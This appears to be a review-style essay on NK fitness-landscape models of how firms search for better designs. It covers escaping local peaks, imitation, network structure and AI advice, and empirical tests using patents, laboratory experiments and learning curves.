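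Local search is the best-supported assumption. Herbert Simon argued that decision makers have limited information and ability to process it, so they look for solutions that are good enough. Wall and Leitner (2020), in *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research*, explain that modellers usually represent this search as hill climbing. Martignoni and colleagues cite studies from various settings that confirm the central role of local search.

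It's less clear that search is blind. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that discovery requires blind variation, in which correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones. Simon replied that trial and error is rarely completely random. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) take a middle position, in which people in organizations act with intention but know only the few alternatives close to their current one. Such limited knowledge might be enough to produce Levinthal's result, because knowing which nearby change is best doesn't help when all of them are worse. Knowing which parts interact would help, and later models of how organizations escape local peaks build on this idea.

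Levinthal's organizations also learn the exact fitness of a new form before adopting it, whereas a real firm often has to put a change into practice to find out how well it works. Even with this advantage, the organizations stall. An occasional misjudgement might even help by moving an organization downhill to a form from which it can climb a higher peak.

The assumption that the landscape stays fixed between shifts is more doubtful. In Levinthal's model an organization's fitness is the same whether it is alone or shares its form with 99 others. *Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes* objects that one firm's decision should alter the landscape for the others, whose reactions then alter it for the first. Firms can also change the payoffs deliberately, which *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance* calls shaping.

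Bisilkas tested what happens when organizations with similar forms have to share customers. At K = 0, where the underlying landscape is smooth, 100 organizations using local search all end up with the same form in the basic model. When they share customers who notice even the smallest difference between firms, they end up with 88 different forms on average, because each organization gains by differing slightly from its rivals. Variety within an industry is poor evidence of a rugged landscape, because competition can produce it too.

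Competition can also reduce variety. At K = 5, when customers overlook small differences, the number of forms falls from 25 to 11. Bisilkas suggests that rivals can force an organization off its position, and that it may then find another hill to climb. If so, some of the stalling in the basic model comes from leaving competition out. Other critics question whether real landscapes are rugged.

### Local peaks and competency traps

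A manager in a competency trap and a manager on a local peak both find that each alternative they try performs worse than the current practice. In the trap, this happens because the staff haven't yet learned to use the alternative, whereas on a local peak it happens because the alternative doesn't fit the rest of the organization. The NK model doesn't include skill that grows with practice, so an organizational form has the same fitness on its first day as after ten years.

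The two problems therefore need different remedies. In the earlier example of a trap, the new practice scores 60 at first and eventually 90, so the firm only has to change one thing and put up with a temporary loss. If the mass producer at 000 hires craftsmen and changes nothing else, its fitness drops from 0.70 to 0.37 and stays there however long it waits. It needs to change the product and the sales channel as well.

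A longer trial can help tell them apart. If performance climbs steadily as people gain experience with the alternative, the first disappointing result probably reflected a lack of skill. If performance stays low after the staff have mastered the new practice, a poor fit with the other parts is more likely. But long trials are expensive, and few firms could afford one for every practice they might change.

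A firm can also have both problems. Suppose years of practice have raised the mass producer's fitness from 0.70 to 0.85. Even if a manager knew about 111 and could change all three parts at once, fitness would first drop to 0.80, and the manager would have to justify the move by skill the firm had not yet acquired.

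## How organizations might get off a peak: models from 1999 onward

Levinthal's organizations get stuck because they consider one change at a time and reject any that lowers performance. From 1999 onward, modellers let their simulated firms search in other ways, such as using a rough map of the landscape, splitting into divisions or copying rivals. Each method helps under some conditions and hurts under others, often depending on how strongly the firm's choices interact.

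### A rough map

In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) gave firms a simplified map of their landscape that covers only some of the N choices. Each combination of those choices is scored by the average fitness of all the designs that contain it. A firm picks the combination with the highest score, however many changes that takes, and then uses local search to settle its remaining choices. Even a crude map was a powerful guide to where to begin, compared with local search alone.

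In the earlier furniture example, makers of made-to-order furniture score 0.53 on average across every workforce and sales channel, and makers of standard furniture score 0.46. A mass producer that knows only these averages switches to made-to-order furniture, and its fitness drops from 0.70 to 0.43. If it keeps the new product and searches its other two choices, it hires craftsmen (0.47), then opens a showroom (0.80) and reaches the global peak. If it reconsiders the product right after the drop, steepest climbing takes it straight back to the lower peak.

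A map can also cover the wrong choice. Firms with showrooms and firms that sell through retailers both average 0.49, so a map of sales channels would have been useless to the mass producer. Gavetti and Levinthal found that firms can benefit from switching to a map that covers different choices, but risk losing what they learned by trial and error under the old one.

Maps become less informative as K rises. If a map covers three of ten choices, its averages vary 55% as much as the scores of individual designs when K = 0, but only 8% as much when K = 9. At K = 9 the landscape is fully random, so every region has about the same mix of good and bad designs.

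Managers entering a new industry have no averages to consult, but they may know a similar industry. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2005) modelled this reasoning by analogy in *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*. Managers in the model choose the features they consider important, find a familiar industry that shares them, and start their local search from the broad policies that worked there. Farjoun (2008) notes in a commentary that analogy is particularly effective when managers identify the features that distinguish their industry. Even long experience is of little use if they match industries on the wrong features. When they choose the right features, knowing more industries keeps improving the results, but more experience of the same industry soon adds little.

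Gavetti and colleagues also found that a firm can follow an analogy too strictly. In *The Value of Moderate Obsession* (2007), Winter, Cattani and Dorsch study how strictly a firm should hold to an idea. Each firm in their model has a preferred direction, which could represent foresight, a theory or plain obsession. At every step, the firm rates the eight neighbouring points by how much each would raise its fitness and how closely each matches its preferred direction. The table shows average fitness after 500 periods, on a scale where the highest point is typically about 100.

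| Weight on the preferred direction | Rugged landscape | Smoother landscape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 94 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 9 |

On rugged landscapes, firms with a moderate weight move past low peaks but still stop at high ones, because the slopes there are steeper and a step down reduces fitness more. Firms with a heavy weight go past high peaks too and continue down the other side.

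The size of the benefit may not carry over to NK landscapes, because the experiment used literal hills above a flat map, built with fractal geometry. The firms also had good directions. They all started in one corner, and the best ground usually lay near the middle. Even when their directions were wrong by 22.5 degrees on average, a moderate weight scored 81 on rugged landscapes, against 62 for a low one. But the experiment included no population of firms heading away from the high ground. Persistence would presumably harm such firms.

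### Dividing the firm

A firm can leave a peak without a map if its divisions sometimes make changes that hurt the firm as a whole. *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003), by Nicolaj Siggelkow and Levinthal, models firms searching a landscape that has just changed. Central management accepts a change only if it improves the whole firm, while a division accepts any change that improves its own contributions, even if it hurts the other division.

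A three-part landscape from Frenken and colleagues can illustrate the difference. It has a global peak at 100 and a lower peak at 010, where a centrally managed firm would stay. Suppose division A controls parts 1 and 2, division B controls part 3, and they take turns.

| Design | Who moved | A's contributions (c1 + c2) | B's contribution (c3) | Firm's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | start | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
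| 011 | B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 111 | A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 110 | B | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 100 | A | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 |

Each move helps the division that makes it. The first two moves hurt the other division so much that the firm's fitness falls from 0.70 to 0.43, but they take the firm off its peak, and after two more moves it reaches the best design.

Divisions don't always stop in such a good place. They may settle on a design that a central manager could improve with one change, or keep undoing each other's work. Siggelkow and Levinthal found that when interactions were pervasive, neither central management nor permanent division led to high performance. The best long-term results came from firms that began with independent divisions and later reunited them. The divided phase kept these firms from settling on a poor design, and reuniting let them coordinate their choices.

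This would not help the furniture maker. From 000, every possible change lowers two of the three contributions and raises none, so no division would make the first change.

Levinthal and Posen found that splitting a firm's search between two divisions can have little effect on average fitness. Their simulated firms make 20 choices, ten in each of two areas such as research and marketing, and each choice depends on five others in its own area and two in the other. Firms with two divisions searching side by side and firms with a single central search both reached an average fitness of 0.69. The divided firms sometimes escaped a poor peak, but the benefit became noticeable only when more interactions linked the two areas.

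### Where to draw the boundaries

Sendil Ethiraj and Levinthal asked what happens when designers misjudge which choices belong together. In the simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004), firms group their choices into modules, search all the modules at the same time, and can swap in whole modules from other designs. Ethiraj and Levinthal compare modules that match the true pattern of interactions with ones that are too large or too small. Firms with overly large modules search too little and settle early on inferior designs. Firms with overly small modules do worse because they keep changing without improving.

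Two choices are enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose the product team does best when its product matches the style of the advertising, and the advertising team does best when its style contrasts with the product. Each team's improvement gives the other a reason to change, so they keep changing forever. A manager responsible for both choices would compare the combined results and stop.

Mistakenly merging blocks and mistakenly splitting them also have unequal consequences if a firm tries every version of each module. In the earlier example of 16 parts in four independent blocks, a firm that knows the blocks finds the best design in 64 trials. If it merges them into two groups of eight, it needs 512 trials but still finds the best design. If it splits the blocks into pairs, it may never find the best design. The best version of a block scores about 0.75 on average. A search that changes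 one pair at a time can stop at any version that beats the six others it can reach by changing a single pair, and these stopping points average about 0.69.

Dividing a problem too finely can still be worthwhile if time is short. Frenken and colleagues point out that firms that do this are likely to get stuck, but that they reach a decent design relatively quickly. A rival that keeps searching for the best design may not survive long enough to use it.

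Levinthal and Massimo Warglien's *Landscape Design* (1999) proposes that a firm can change the interactions themselves instead of adapting its search to them. Standard interfaces between the parts of a product, for example, lower K, so a team can safely improve its own part without knowing the others. Local search then leads to the same result wherever it starts. Designs with more interdependence encourage more varied exploration but are harder to coordinate.

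Lowering K makes a firm's results more reliable, but it may also prevent the firm from achieving the best results, because removing interactions removes the chance of finding parts that work exceptionally well together.

A firm might sometimes want a more rugged landscape. Winter and colleagues observe that on a smooth hilltop a firm can drift away from the best design without noticing, because each small departure barely lowers performance. They interpret just-in-time production, which keeps very little spare stock, as a deliberate remedy. Small faults quickly become costly, so managers find and fix them.

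### Copying a better firm

A firm on a low peak could also copy a firm on a higher one. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), Jan Rivkin used the NK model to explain why successful strategies can be hard to imitate even when rivals can see most of what the leader does. In his model, imitators make small copying errors. These do little harm when the firm's decisions are mostly independent, but can eliminate most of the benefit of copying when the decisions are highly interdependent.

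A firm that copies each of ten choices with 95% accuracy has a 60% chance of getting all ten right. If K = 0, one mistake lowers fitness by 0.03 on average, and local search soon corrects it. If K = 9, the average peak has a fitness of 0.64, and a copy with one mistake has a fitness of about 0.49, slightly worse than a random design. The mistake is also harder to correct, because an imitator taking random uphill steps restores the original design with its first improvement only about a quarter of the time.

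Checking a practice before adopting it can reduce this risk. In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) let firms copy a few choices at a time once their local search had stalled, either from a successful peer or from a catalogue of practices shared by high performers. Some firms adopted these choices blindly, while others first compared how well several candidates fit their existing design.

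Blind copying from the catalogue never outperformed copying a peer. Choosing from the catalogue by fit did better than both kinds of blind copying, and its advantage grew with interdependence. Most of the benefit came from comparing about eight candidates. The method worked even with considerable error in judging fit, but failed when the judgement was unrelated to the real effect.

Firms that compared pieces of a peer's design gained about as much at first. They did best on 31% of landscapes when the problem was smallest but on no more than 8% when it was larger, because a few peers cannot supply enough different solutions to a large problem.

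### How fast good ideas should spread

Even accurate copying can hurt a population, because firms that copy the same leader end up in the same basin of attraction. David Lazer and Allan Friedman examined this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) by placing 100 agents on landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5. In each round, an agent copied its most successful contact if that contact was doing better than the agent, and otherwise tried a change of its own.

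When every agent could see every other, the population improved quickly but soon settled on one design. When agents had few contacts, they improved more slowly at first but reached a better final result. A good design can reach everyone in a fully connected network in one round, but it can take 99 rounds to travel along a line of 100 agents. In the meantime, agents farther away go on improving other designs, one of which may lead to a higher peak.

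Sparse communication is an advantage only if the search has enough time. A dense network does better when the search must end early, and also on a smooth landscape, which has only one peak.

What firms copy may affect how much variety they lose. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms with 48 choices each. Diversity, on the paper's measure, fell by 0.140 when firms copied the best visible peer and by 0.060 when they chose from a shared catalogue according to local fit. The two cases differ in both the source of the practices and the way firms adopt them together, so the comparison can't show which difference preserved the variety.

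Their diverse populations also did well when the landscape changed. In the most extreme test, it changed so completely halfway through that the old scores didn't predict the new ones. Even then, a diverse population finished ahead of a uniform population on a landscape that never changed.

### Advice from AI

An AI system that gives everyone the same advice can act like a very dense network. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) models communities of 100 research teams, each facing 20 choices. An AI system can advise on ten of the choices, such as how to analyse data. In each round, a team copies a better-performing contact, asks the AI, or tries a change within its own speciality.

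In the basic version, the AI recommends the ten settings the best-performing team is using. A team adopts them only if they improve its overall performance, but asking uses up the round either way. Compared with identical communities without AI, this uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average. All the communities eventually converged on one design, so the measure reflects how much variety they had before then.

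Despite the loss of variety, light or moderate use of AI improved the final result if at least 80% of the dependencies stayed within the two halves of the problem. If the share was 70% or lower, the benefit was negligible at best, and heavy use did harm. With more dependencies crossing between the halves, good settings for one half often clashed with what a team was doing in the other, and the team wasted a round in which it might have found something new.

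Teams with narrow specialities gained the most, because the AI covered choices they could not explore themselves. When each team could explore 15 of the 20 choices, its early gains from AI often turned into losses by the end.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two remedies. If the AI picked at random from the top tenth of teams, its advice was more varied but still not tailored to each team's circumstances, so it helped only when the two halves were largely separate. If the AI instead identified the single change that would help a particular team most, it improved results under a much wider range of conditions. At low rates of use, it also preserved or slightly increased diversity.

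These results depend on what the simulated AI can do. The uniform adviser only passes on what one team has found, so the model may understate the value of an AI system that can find better designs itself. The personal adviser has exact information about how each change would affect each team. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same.

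In *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) recommend that a capable person search first and the AI build on the result. They call their model an NK model, but a design's payoff is the share of its parts in state 1, so the landscape has only one peak. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how people and AI might escape local peaks together.

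### Accepting a decline

The simplest way to cross a valley is to accept lower performance for a while. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) lets firms do this by judging themselves against their rivals. Each firm has two reference points, an aspiration and a survival point. It stops searching once it reaches its aspiration, such as a place among the top 25% of firms. It refuses any change that would take it below its survival point, such as the cutoff for the bottom 25%.

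A firm below its aspiration looks at all the designs one change away. If any of them would meet its aspiration, it picks one of those at random. Otherwise it moves at random to any design above its survival point, even if its performance falls. The firm can therefore wander across a wide range of acceptable designs, much as a population can drift through neutral moves, which leave fitness unchanged. As its rivals improve, its aspiration and survival point both rise, and a firm that had been satisfied has to start searching again.

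In the standard NK model, firms stay scattered over local peaks. But when firms had a very low survival point and an aspiration above roughly the 40th percentile, whole populations eventually found the best design, even on complex landscapes. High aspirations helped mainly in the short run. Firms that wanted only top performance but would not tolerate a poor result along the way did worst.

Zeijen and colleagues use Research In Motion, the maker of BlackBerry, as an example. After the iPhone appeared, the company added a clickable screen and an app store, but it was reluctant to give up its keyboard because it expected performance to suffer. In their reading, the company's survival point was too high for it to leave its old peak.

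Tolerating a decline in performance becomes dangerous when weak firms go out of business. The researchers had nine groups of ten firms compete, each group with different reference points, and replaced five firms per period, with poor performers more at risk. The firms that survived best aimed for the top 25% and refused to fall into the bottom 25%. When only one firm left per period, the group that came to dominate was content to be in the top half and would risk almost any decline, but its dominance took about 500 periods to emerge.

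Levinthal and Posen measured how often such competition removes the wrong firms. They let selection eliminate about 95% of 200 firms over 100 periods, then checked whether the survivors were the firms that would have ranked highest if none had been eliminated. Even when firms could evaluate a change before making it, 65% of the survivors would not have been among the highest-ranked. That share was 71% when firms had to try a change to learn its effect, and 77% when they worked on one half of the problem before starting the other.

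Selection still did better than random elimination, which would have been wrong about 95% of the time. The errors also had little effect on average performance, since the surviving populations with the 65% and 71% error rates differed in average fitness by only about 0.005. The errors matter more if the goal is the best design that any firm could have found, because selection may have eliminated the firm that was heading for it.

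Firms in most of these models also know exactly how good a design is once they have evaluated it. *Cautious Exploitation* uses a model in which the same choice can turn out well one day and badly the next. Deliberately trying alternatives helped when good options were hard to find but easy to recognize. When options were hard to judge, firms did better by mostly staying with the one they believed was best and changing that belief slowly. A firm that cannot tell a local peak from a run of bad luck may therefore do worse if it abandons its current design too readily.

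### What counts as close

Whether a design is a local peak depends on which changes a firm can make in one step, and most of the methods described here help a firm reach distant designs. A map, an analogy or a rival's example lets a firm change several choices together without trying every combination. Independent divisions and low survival points let the firm pass through worse designs on the way. Rivkin modelled the most direct method in unpublished work from 1998, in which firms pay for the ability to evaluate changes to several policies at once, and pay more to consider more policies together.

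Sparse networks, judging practices by local fit, and weak selection all keep other designs in use until someone can discover where they lead, but they slow progress in the meantime. Some programs that rewrite their own code keep an archive of earlier versions for the same reason. Levinthal and Warglien's proposal differs from all of these because it changes the scores themselves. Only a firm with some control over how its choices interact can use it.

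## Tests with patents, laboratory subjects and cost records, 2001 to the present

Most of the results so far come from simulated firms. In *Is innovation failure just a dead end?*, Cefis, Leoncini and Marengo (2024) still described comparisons with data as very uncommon. Those that exist use patents, surveys of firms, laboratory tasks and records of production costs.

### Estimating K from patents

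The best-known test is *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), by Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson. They treated an invention as a combination of components and represented the components by the US patent office's subclasses, which are narrow technical categories. N is the number of subclasses on a patent.

Patents don't record how strongly the components interact, so Fleming and Sorenson inferred it from earlier patents. A component that inventors have combined with many different partners probably fits easily with others. If it has appeared in many patents but always with the same few partners, it is probably sensitive to what surrounds it. They calculated two quantities:

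ease of combining a subclass = number of different subclasses it has appeared with / number of earlier patents in it

K of a patent = number of its subclasses / sum of their ease scores

Suppose subclass A has appeared in 100 earlier patents alongside 80 different subclasses, and subclass B in 100 patents alongside 20. Dividing subclasses by patents gives ease scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so a patent that combines A and B has an estimated K of 2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 2. Two subclasses like A would give 1.25, and two like B would give 5. This estimate ranks inventions by interdependence, but it isn't a count of the links between parts, as K is in the model.

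Fleming and Sorenson studied 17,264 US patents granted in May and June 1990, measuring each invention's usefulness by the number of later patents that cited it over roughly the next six years. Inventions with intermediate interdependence were the most useful. They interpreted the decline in usefulness at high K as a complexity catastrophe, but also concluded that invention differs from biological evolution in important ways.

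Inventors may rarely combine two components because they interact badly or because nobody has seen a reason to try, and the estimate of K doesn't separate these cases. It is also based on subclasses, so two patents filed at the same time under the same subclasses get the same K even if their parts interact differently. Patents cover finished inventions, so they leave out most of the designs that inventors tried and rejected. Those designs would show whether a search had reached a peak.

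Later work with similar measures was more favourable to the model. Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, compared the model's full set of predictions with patent data, because earlier studies had each tested only some of them, with mixed results. The model fit the data imperfectly, but better than researchers had thought. Matching a full set of predictions is harder than matching one curve, but the comparison still depends on patent-based measures of complexity.

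Theoretical models suggest that an industry's average profitability peaks at moderate interdependence. One reason is that rivals easily copy a good strategy when choices are independent, while few firms find a good one when every choice depends on all the others. Earlier data hadn't supported this prediction, but *Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability* supports it for 135 industries between 1988 and 1996. The study uses more than 1.93 million patents to measure how often inventors use pieces of knowledge together. It follows each industry over time, which helps rule out explanations based on the industry's fixed characteristics. But an industry average can't show whether a particular firm was stuck on a local peak.

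### Dutch firms after a failed project

Cefis and colleagues first used the model to ask whether a firm is heading in the wrong direction if it changes one part and its performance falls. They simulated landscapes with N = 12, made every possible one-part change from every design, and followed each with a second change, counting a success when the final design was better than the original. The chance of success after an initial fall in performance rose with K.

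The increase is small, however. After a first step down, the chance that a second change leads to a score above the starting point works out at 25% when K = 0, because the second change must be an improvement and must also outweigh the first loss. At K = 11, where the scores are unrelated, the chance is 33%, compared with 67% after a first step up on the same landscapes. A step down is therefore a bad sign even on the most rugged landscape, although a weaker one than on a smooth landscape.

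The researchers then used Dutch innovation surveys from 1994 to 2014, which gave them 3,496 observations of firms with 10 to 250 employees. They examined whether firms that had abandoned an innovation project later earned a larger share of their sales from new products, and whether this link was stronger in industries with complex technologies. They treated products new to the firm but already on the market as small changes, and products new to the market as large ones.

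For products new to the firm, the coefficient on an abandoned project was 1.47 in complex industries and 0.98 in the others. Cefis and colleagues interpret this as confirmation. But the standard errors are 0.47 and 0.32, so the difference of 0.49 has a standard error of about 0.57 and could easily be due to chance. The coefficients also apply to a firm with no outside sources of knowledge and almost no spending on innovation. In both groups of industries, the estimated benefit shrinks as spending rises.

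Their simulations also implied that after a failure in a complex industry, small and large changes would be about equally likely to succeed. The estimates were 1.47 for products new to the firm and 0.86 for products new to the market. The researchers accept that this is not strong support for the model, but the standard errors are too large for it to be clear evidence against the model either.

A more basic problem is that the survey and the model describe different events. In the model, a firm crosses a valley by adopting the worse design and continuing from there, whereas a firm in the survey has dropped its project. If the surveyed firm later does better, it may have learned something useful without crossing a valley. Cefis and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of industries doesn't fully match complexity in the NK sense.

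### People searching alone

In a laboratory, the experimenter builds the landscape and knows K exactly. Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, gave people NK tasks of varying complexity and observed how they searched. People stayed close to their current design after a success and gradually tried more distant ones after failures. Complexity affected this behaviour only indirectly, by changing how often people succeeded or failed.

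The participants also gave up on local improvement too early, which is almost the opposite of the problem in Levinthal's model. Someone who moves on after trying a few neighbouring designs won't get stuck on a local peak, but may miss a better design one step away. An experiment with individuals can't show whether firms make the same mistake, since a firm's budgets and routines may keep it from changing when its employees would rather try something else.

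People also take larger steps than the standard model allows. Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019), in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, report that participants in several experiments changed about 2.5 elements at a time on average. Larger steps leave fewer local peaks to get stuck on, but only if the searcher checks every design within reach. In a design with ten elements, a searcher can reach 175 others by changing up to three elements, and few people would have the patience to try them all.

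People base some of these larger steps on what they have learned. In a laboratory task in Vuculescu's *Searching far away from the lamp-post* (2016), the landscape had a hidden hierarchical pattern. As people learned about the pattern, they began to make moves based on it, which neither local search nor random jumps would explain.

A version with eight two-state parts shows why this helps. The parts form four pairs, and a pair scores well if its two states differ. At the next level, two pairs score well together if one is the reverse of the other, and the same rule applies to the two halves of the design. All 16 designs with four correct pairs are local peaks for someone who changes one part at a time, but only two of them are the best. Someone who has noticed the pairs can reverse a whole pair in one move and keep climbing.

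Vuculescu and colleagues catalogued the moves people made on this kind of problem and built a hill climber that used them. The landscape was much smoother for this climber than for one that changed single parts. But the researchers had tailored the moves to the problem after watching people solve it. People may not find equally useful moves on a problem with a less regular pattern.

The usual measure of difficulty, K divided by N, does not capture any of this. Vuculescu and colleagues discuss an alternative from the computer scientists Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest, the correlation between a design's fitness and its distance from the global peak. If the correlation is −0.15 or below, the landscape counts as straightforward, because fitness tends to rise as the search gets closer to the peak. Near zero, fitness gives little guidance. At 0.15 or above, following fitness leads the search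 away from the best design.

The furniture maker's landscape has a correlation of −0.19 and so counts as straightforward, even though steepest climbing misses the global peak from half of the starting designs. Calculating the correlation also requires knowing where the global peak is, so an experimenter can do it for a laboratory task but a manager can't do it for a firm.

### People searching in groups

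Lazer and Friedman's simulations suggested that groups find better solutions to complex problems when good ideas spread slowly. Some experiments have supported this, and others have contradicted it.

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people. Groups in which information spread quickly did better, even on a problem that should have favoured slow communication. However, participants explored a surface with two coordinates, which has far fewer directions to move in than an NK landscape with many parts.

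Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the reverse with 180 data scientists, who built statistical models by adding or removing one variable at a time. One problem had 14 variables, giving 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for 15 rounds from the same starting models. Members of one group saw the four best solutions in the whole group, while members of the other saw only the solutions of four neighbours.

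After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the well-connected groups. By the end, the sparsely connected groups were ahead in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, one type of group would lead in all eight trials in only about 1 in 128 such experiments. The sparsely connected groups' best solutions were 20% better on average, and they found the best possible model in four trials, while the well-connected groups never found it. Both types of group explored equally often, but people in the sparsely connected groups were spread across more of the landscape.

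The software enforced local search by returning participants to their old model whenever a change made it worse. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people follow this rule, but Billinger and colleagues give reason to doubt that people would follow it by choice. The stakes were also low, with a maximum payment of $10.

The two results may be compatible. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had already found that the best network depends on the problem. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found in simulations that the best network also depends on how people copy. Sparse networks did better when people copied the best performer they could see, and dense networks did better when people copied the most common solution. *Copy or collaborate?* adds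 that fully connected groups do better than groups arranged in a line when they collaborate for at least one round before they start copying.

### Costs that fall more and more slowly

Cost records cover much longer periods than these experiments. Since a 1936 study of aircraft production, researchers have found that the unit cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number produced doubles. With a typical drop of 20%, the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. Cost then follows a power law in total production, and its graph is called a learning curve or experience curve.

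Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (2000), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, derived such curves from a model similar to NK. The model treats a production process as a recipe whose steps affect one another's costs, and a factory learns by trying changes to the recipe. The simulated costs match observed curves, but this is weak evidence for interdependence because the match depends on choosing suitable parameter values and a simpler model without interactions also produces a power law. The economist John Muth derived that result in 1986 from random search for a better version of a single component.

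Interactions might still explain why some costs fall faster than others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified the recipe model enough to derive this effect. The total cost of a design is the sum of its components' costs. Each attempt at improvement picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and for the d − 1 others that it affects. The change is kept only if the combined cost of these d components falls. After many attempts t, the total cost follows

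c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here d corresponds roughly to K + 1, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component. The number of components affects how long the curve takes to settle into this pattern but not how steep the curve eventually is.

With one component and γ = 1, a new version's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten finds a cheaper version, and that version costs 0.05 on average. At a cost of 0.05, one attempt in twenty finds an improvement. Each success halves the cost on average and doubles the wait for the next one, so cost falls in proportion to 1/t. If three components change together, an attempt succeeds only if their combined cost falls, and halving that cost makes the next success eight times rarer.

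| γd | Cost after twice as many attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times |
| 6 | 89% | 64 times |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times |

The typical learning curve corresponds to γd = 3. If γ = 1, for example, each component would affect two others.

Real components differ in how many others they affect, which can create bottlenecks. Engineers can lower a component's cost by changing that component or any other that affects it, most easily by making the change that disturbs the fewest components. The component whose easiest improvement disturbs the most components eventually determines how fast the whole technology improves. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, costs stay almost flat for long periods and then drop sharply. If several are equally hard, costs fall more steadily.

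McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the theory by comparing a product's cost history with engineers' maps of how its components interact, but they did not carry out the test. It would be difficult because nobody has a good independent measure of γ, so a slow decline in cost could mean either a highly connected design or components that are hard to improve. Companies also don't record the number of attempts at improvement, so researchers have to substitute total production, research spending or time.

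### Slowing down and stopping

A search that slows as a power law can still make any given improvement if it continues long enough, whereas a local search that has reached a peak has stopped permanently. Search in McNerney and colleagues' model slows but never stops, because they assume an unlimited supply of versions of each component, with costs down to zero, so a cheaper combination always exists. In Levinthal's model each part has two states, so an organization can run out of small changes to try. The original recipe model also had a limited number of versions of each step, so its costs must eventually stop falling.

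The two cases are hard to tell apart in data. If total production grows by 5% in a year, costs fall by 1.6% when γd = 3 but by only 0.5% when γd = 10. A small rise in wages or material prices could hide the smaller decline. A bottleneck creates a similar problem, because the technology looks as if it has stopped improving until a rare improvement occurs.

Industry records can also make it hard to see which firms have stopped improving. McNerney and colleagues plot the falling cost of photovoltaic cells, among other technologies. Such a curve can keep falling because a newcomer with a different design replaces a manufacturer that could no longer improve its own. The curve is good evidence that the industry as a whole kept finding improvements, but not that each firm did.

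### Has anyone seen a firm on a local peak?

No published study appears to have directly observed a firm on a local peak in the model's sense. An observer would have to list the firm's choices, decide what counts as one step, and show that every step would lower performance and that a better design existed. For a firm with 20 two-state choices, testing every one-choice change would take 20 separate trials from the same starting point. Each trial would have to last until the staff had mastered the new practice, or the observer could mistake a competency trap for a local peak. The market would also have to stay the same throughout.

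Case histories such as BlackBerry's attachment to its keyboard look like examples of firms stuck on local peaks, but nobody knows how the designs the company never tried would have performed. The experiment by Brackbill and Centola gives stronger evidence, because the researchers knew the best possible model for every problem and could see that the well-connected groups never reached it. But the groups, made up of data scientists, had only 15 rounds to search, and some may still have been able to improve their models when the rounds ended.

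## Doubts about whether real landscapes are as rugged as the model

Nobody has directly observed a firm on a local peak, so the claim that firms get stuck on them depends heavily on how closely the NK model resembles real landscapes. Some management scholars doubt that it does, because the model fills its tables at random and simplifies firms so much. Others argue that a search can often get around a valley by a level path. Biologists have also begun to measure whole landscapes, and some of these have hundreds of peaks, but few searches get stuck on the low ones.

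### Ordered interactions

When one part changes in the NK model, every contribution that depends on it becomes a new random number. If craftsmen are valuable to a firm that makes furniture to order, this reveals nothing about their value to a firm that makes standard pieces. Economists more often describe an interaction as an amount added to the separate effects of two choices. Rahmandad (2019), in *Interdependence, complementarity, and ruggedness of performance landscapes*, builds landscapes in this way. With three choices, the score is

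F = c0 + c1s1 + c2s2 + c3s3 + c12s1s2 + c13s1s3 + c23s2s3 + c123s1s2s3

Each s is 0 or 1, so a coefficient counts only if all the choices it refers to are in state 1. The coefficients are random numbers that can be positive or negative.

The furniture maker's landscape can take this form too. With rounded coefficients, it is

F = 0.70 − 0.27s1 − 0.33s2 − 0.33s3 + 0.37s1s2 + 0.30s1s3 + 0.37s2s3

Made-to-order products, craftsmen and a showroom each lower fitness when the firm adopts them alone, but every pair of them brings an extra gain.

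Landscapes with random coefficients have far fewer peaks than NK landscapes. When 14 choices all interact, Rahmandad counts 27 peaks on average, compared with 1,092 in the NK model. The table gives the average number of peaks for 12 choices. In the centralized pattern, a few choices influence many of the others.

| K, or depth of interaction | NK, random pattern | NK, centralized pattern | Rahmandad's landscapes |
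|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 60.8 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 32.6 | 14.9 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because K is the number of other choices that affect each contribution, while depth limits how many choices can interact at once.

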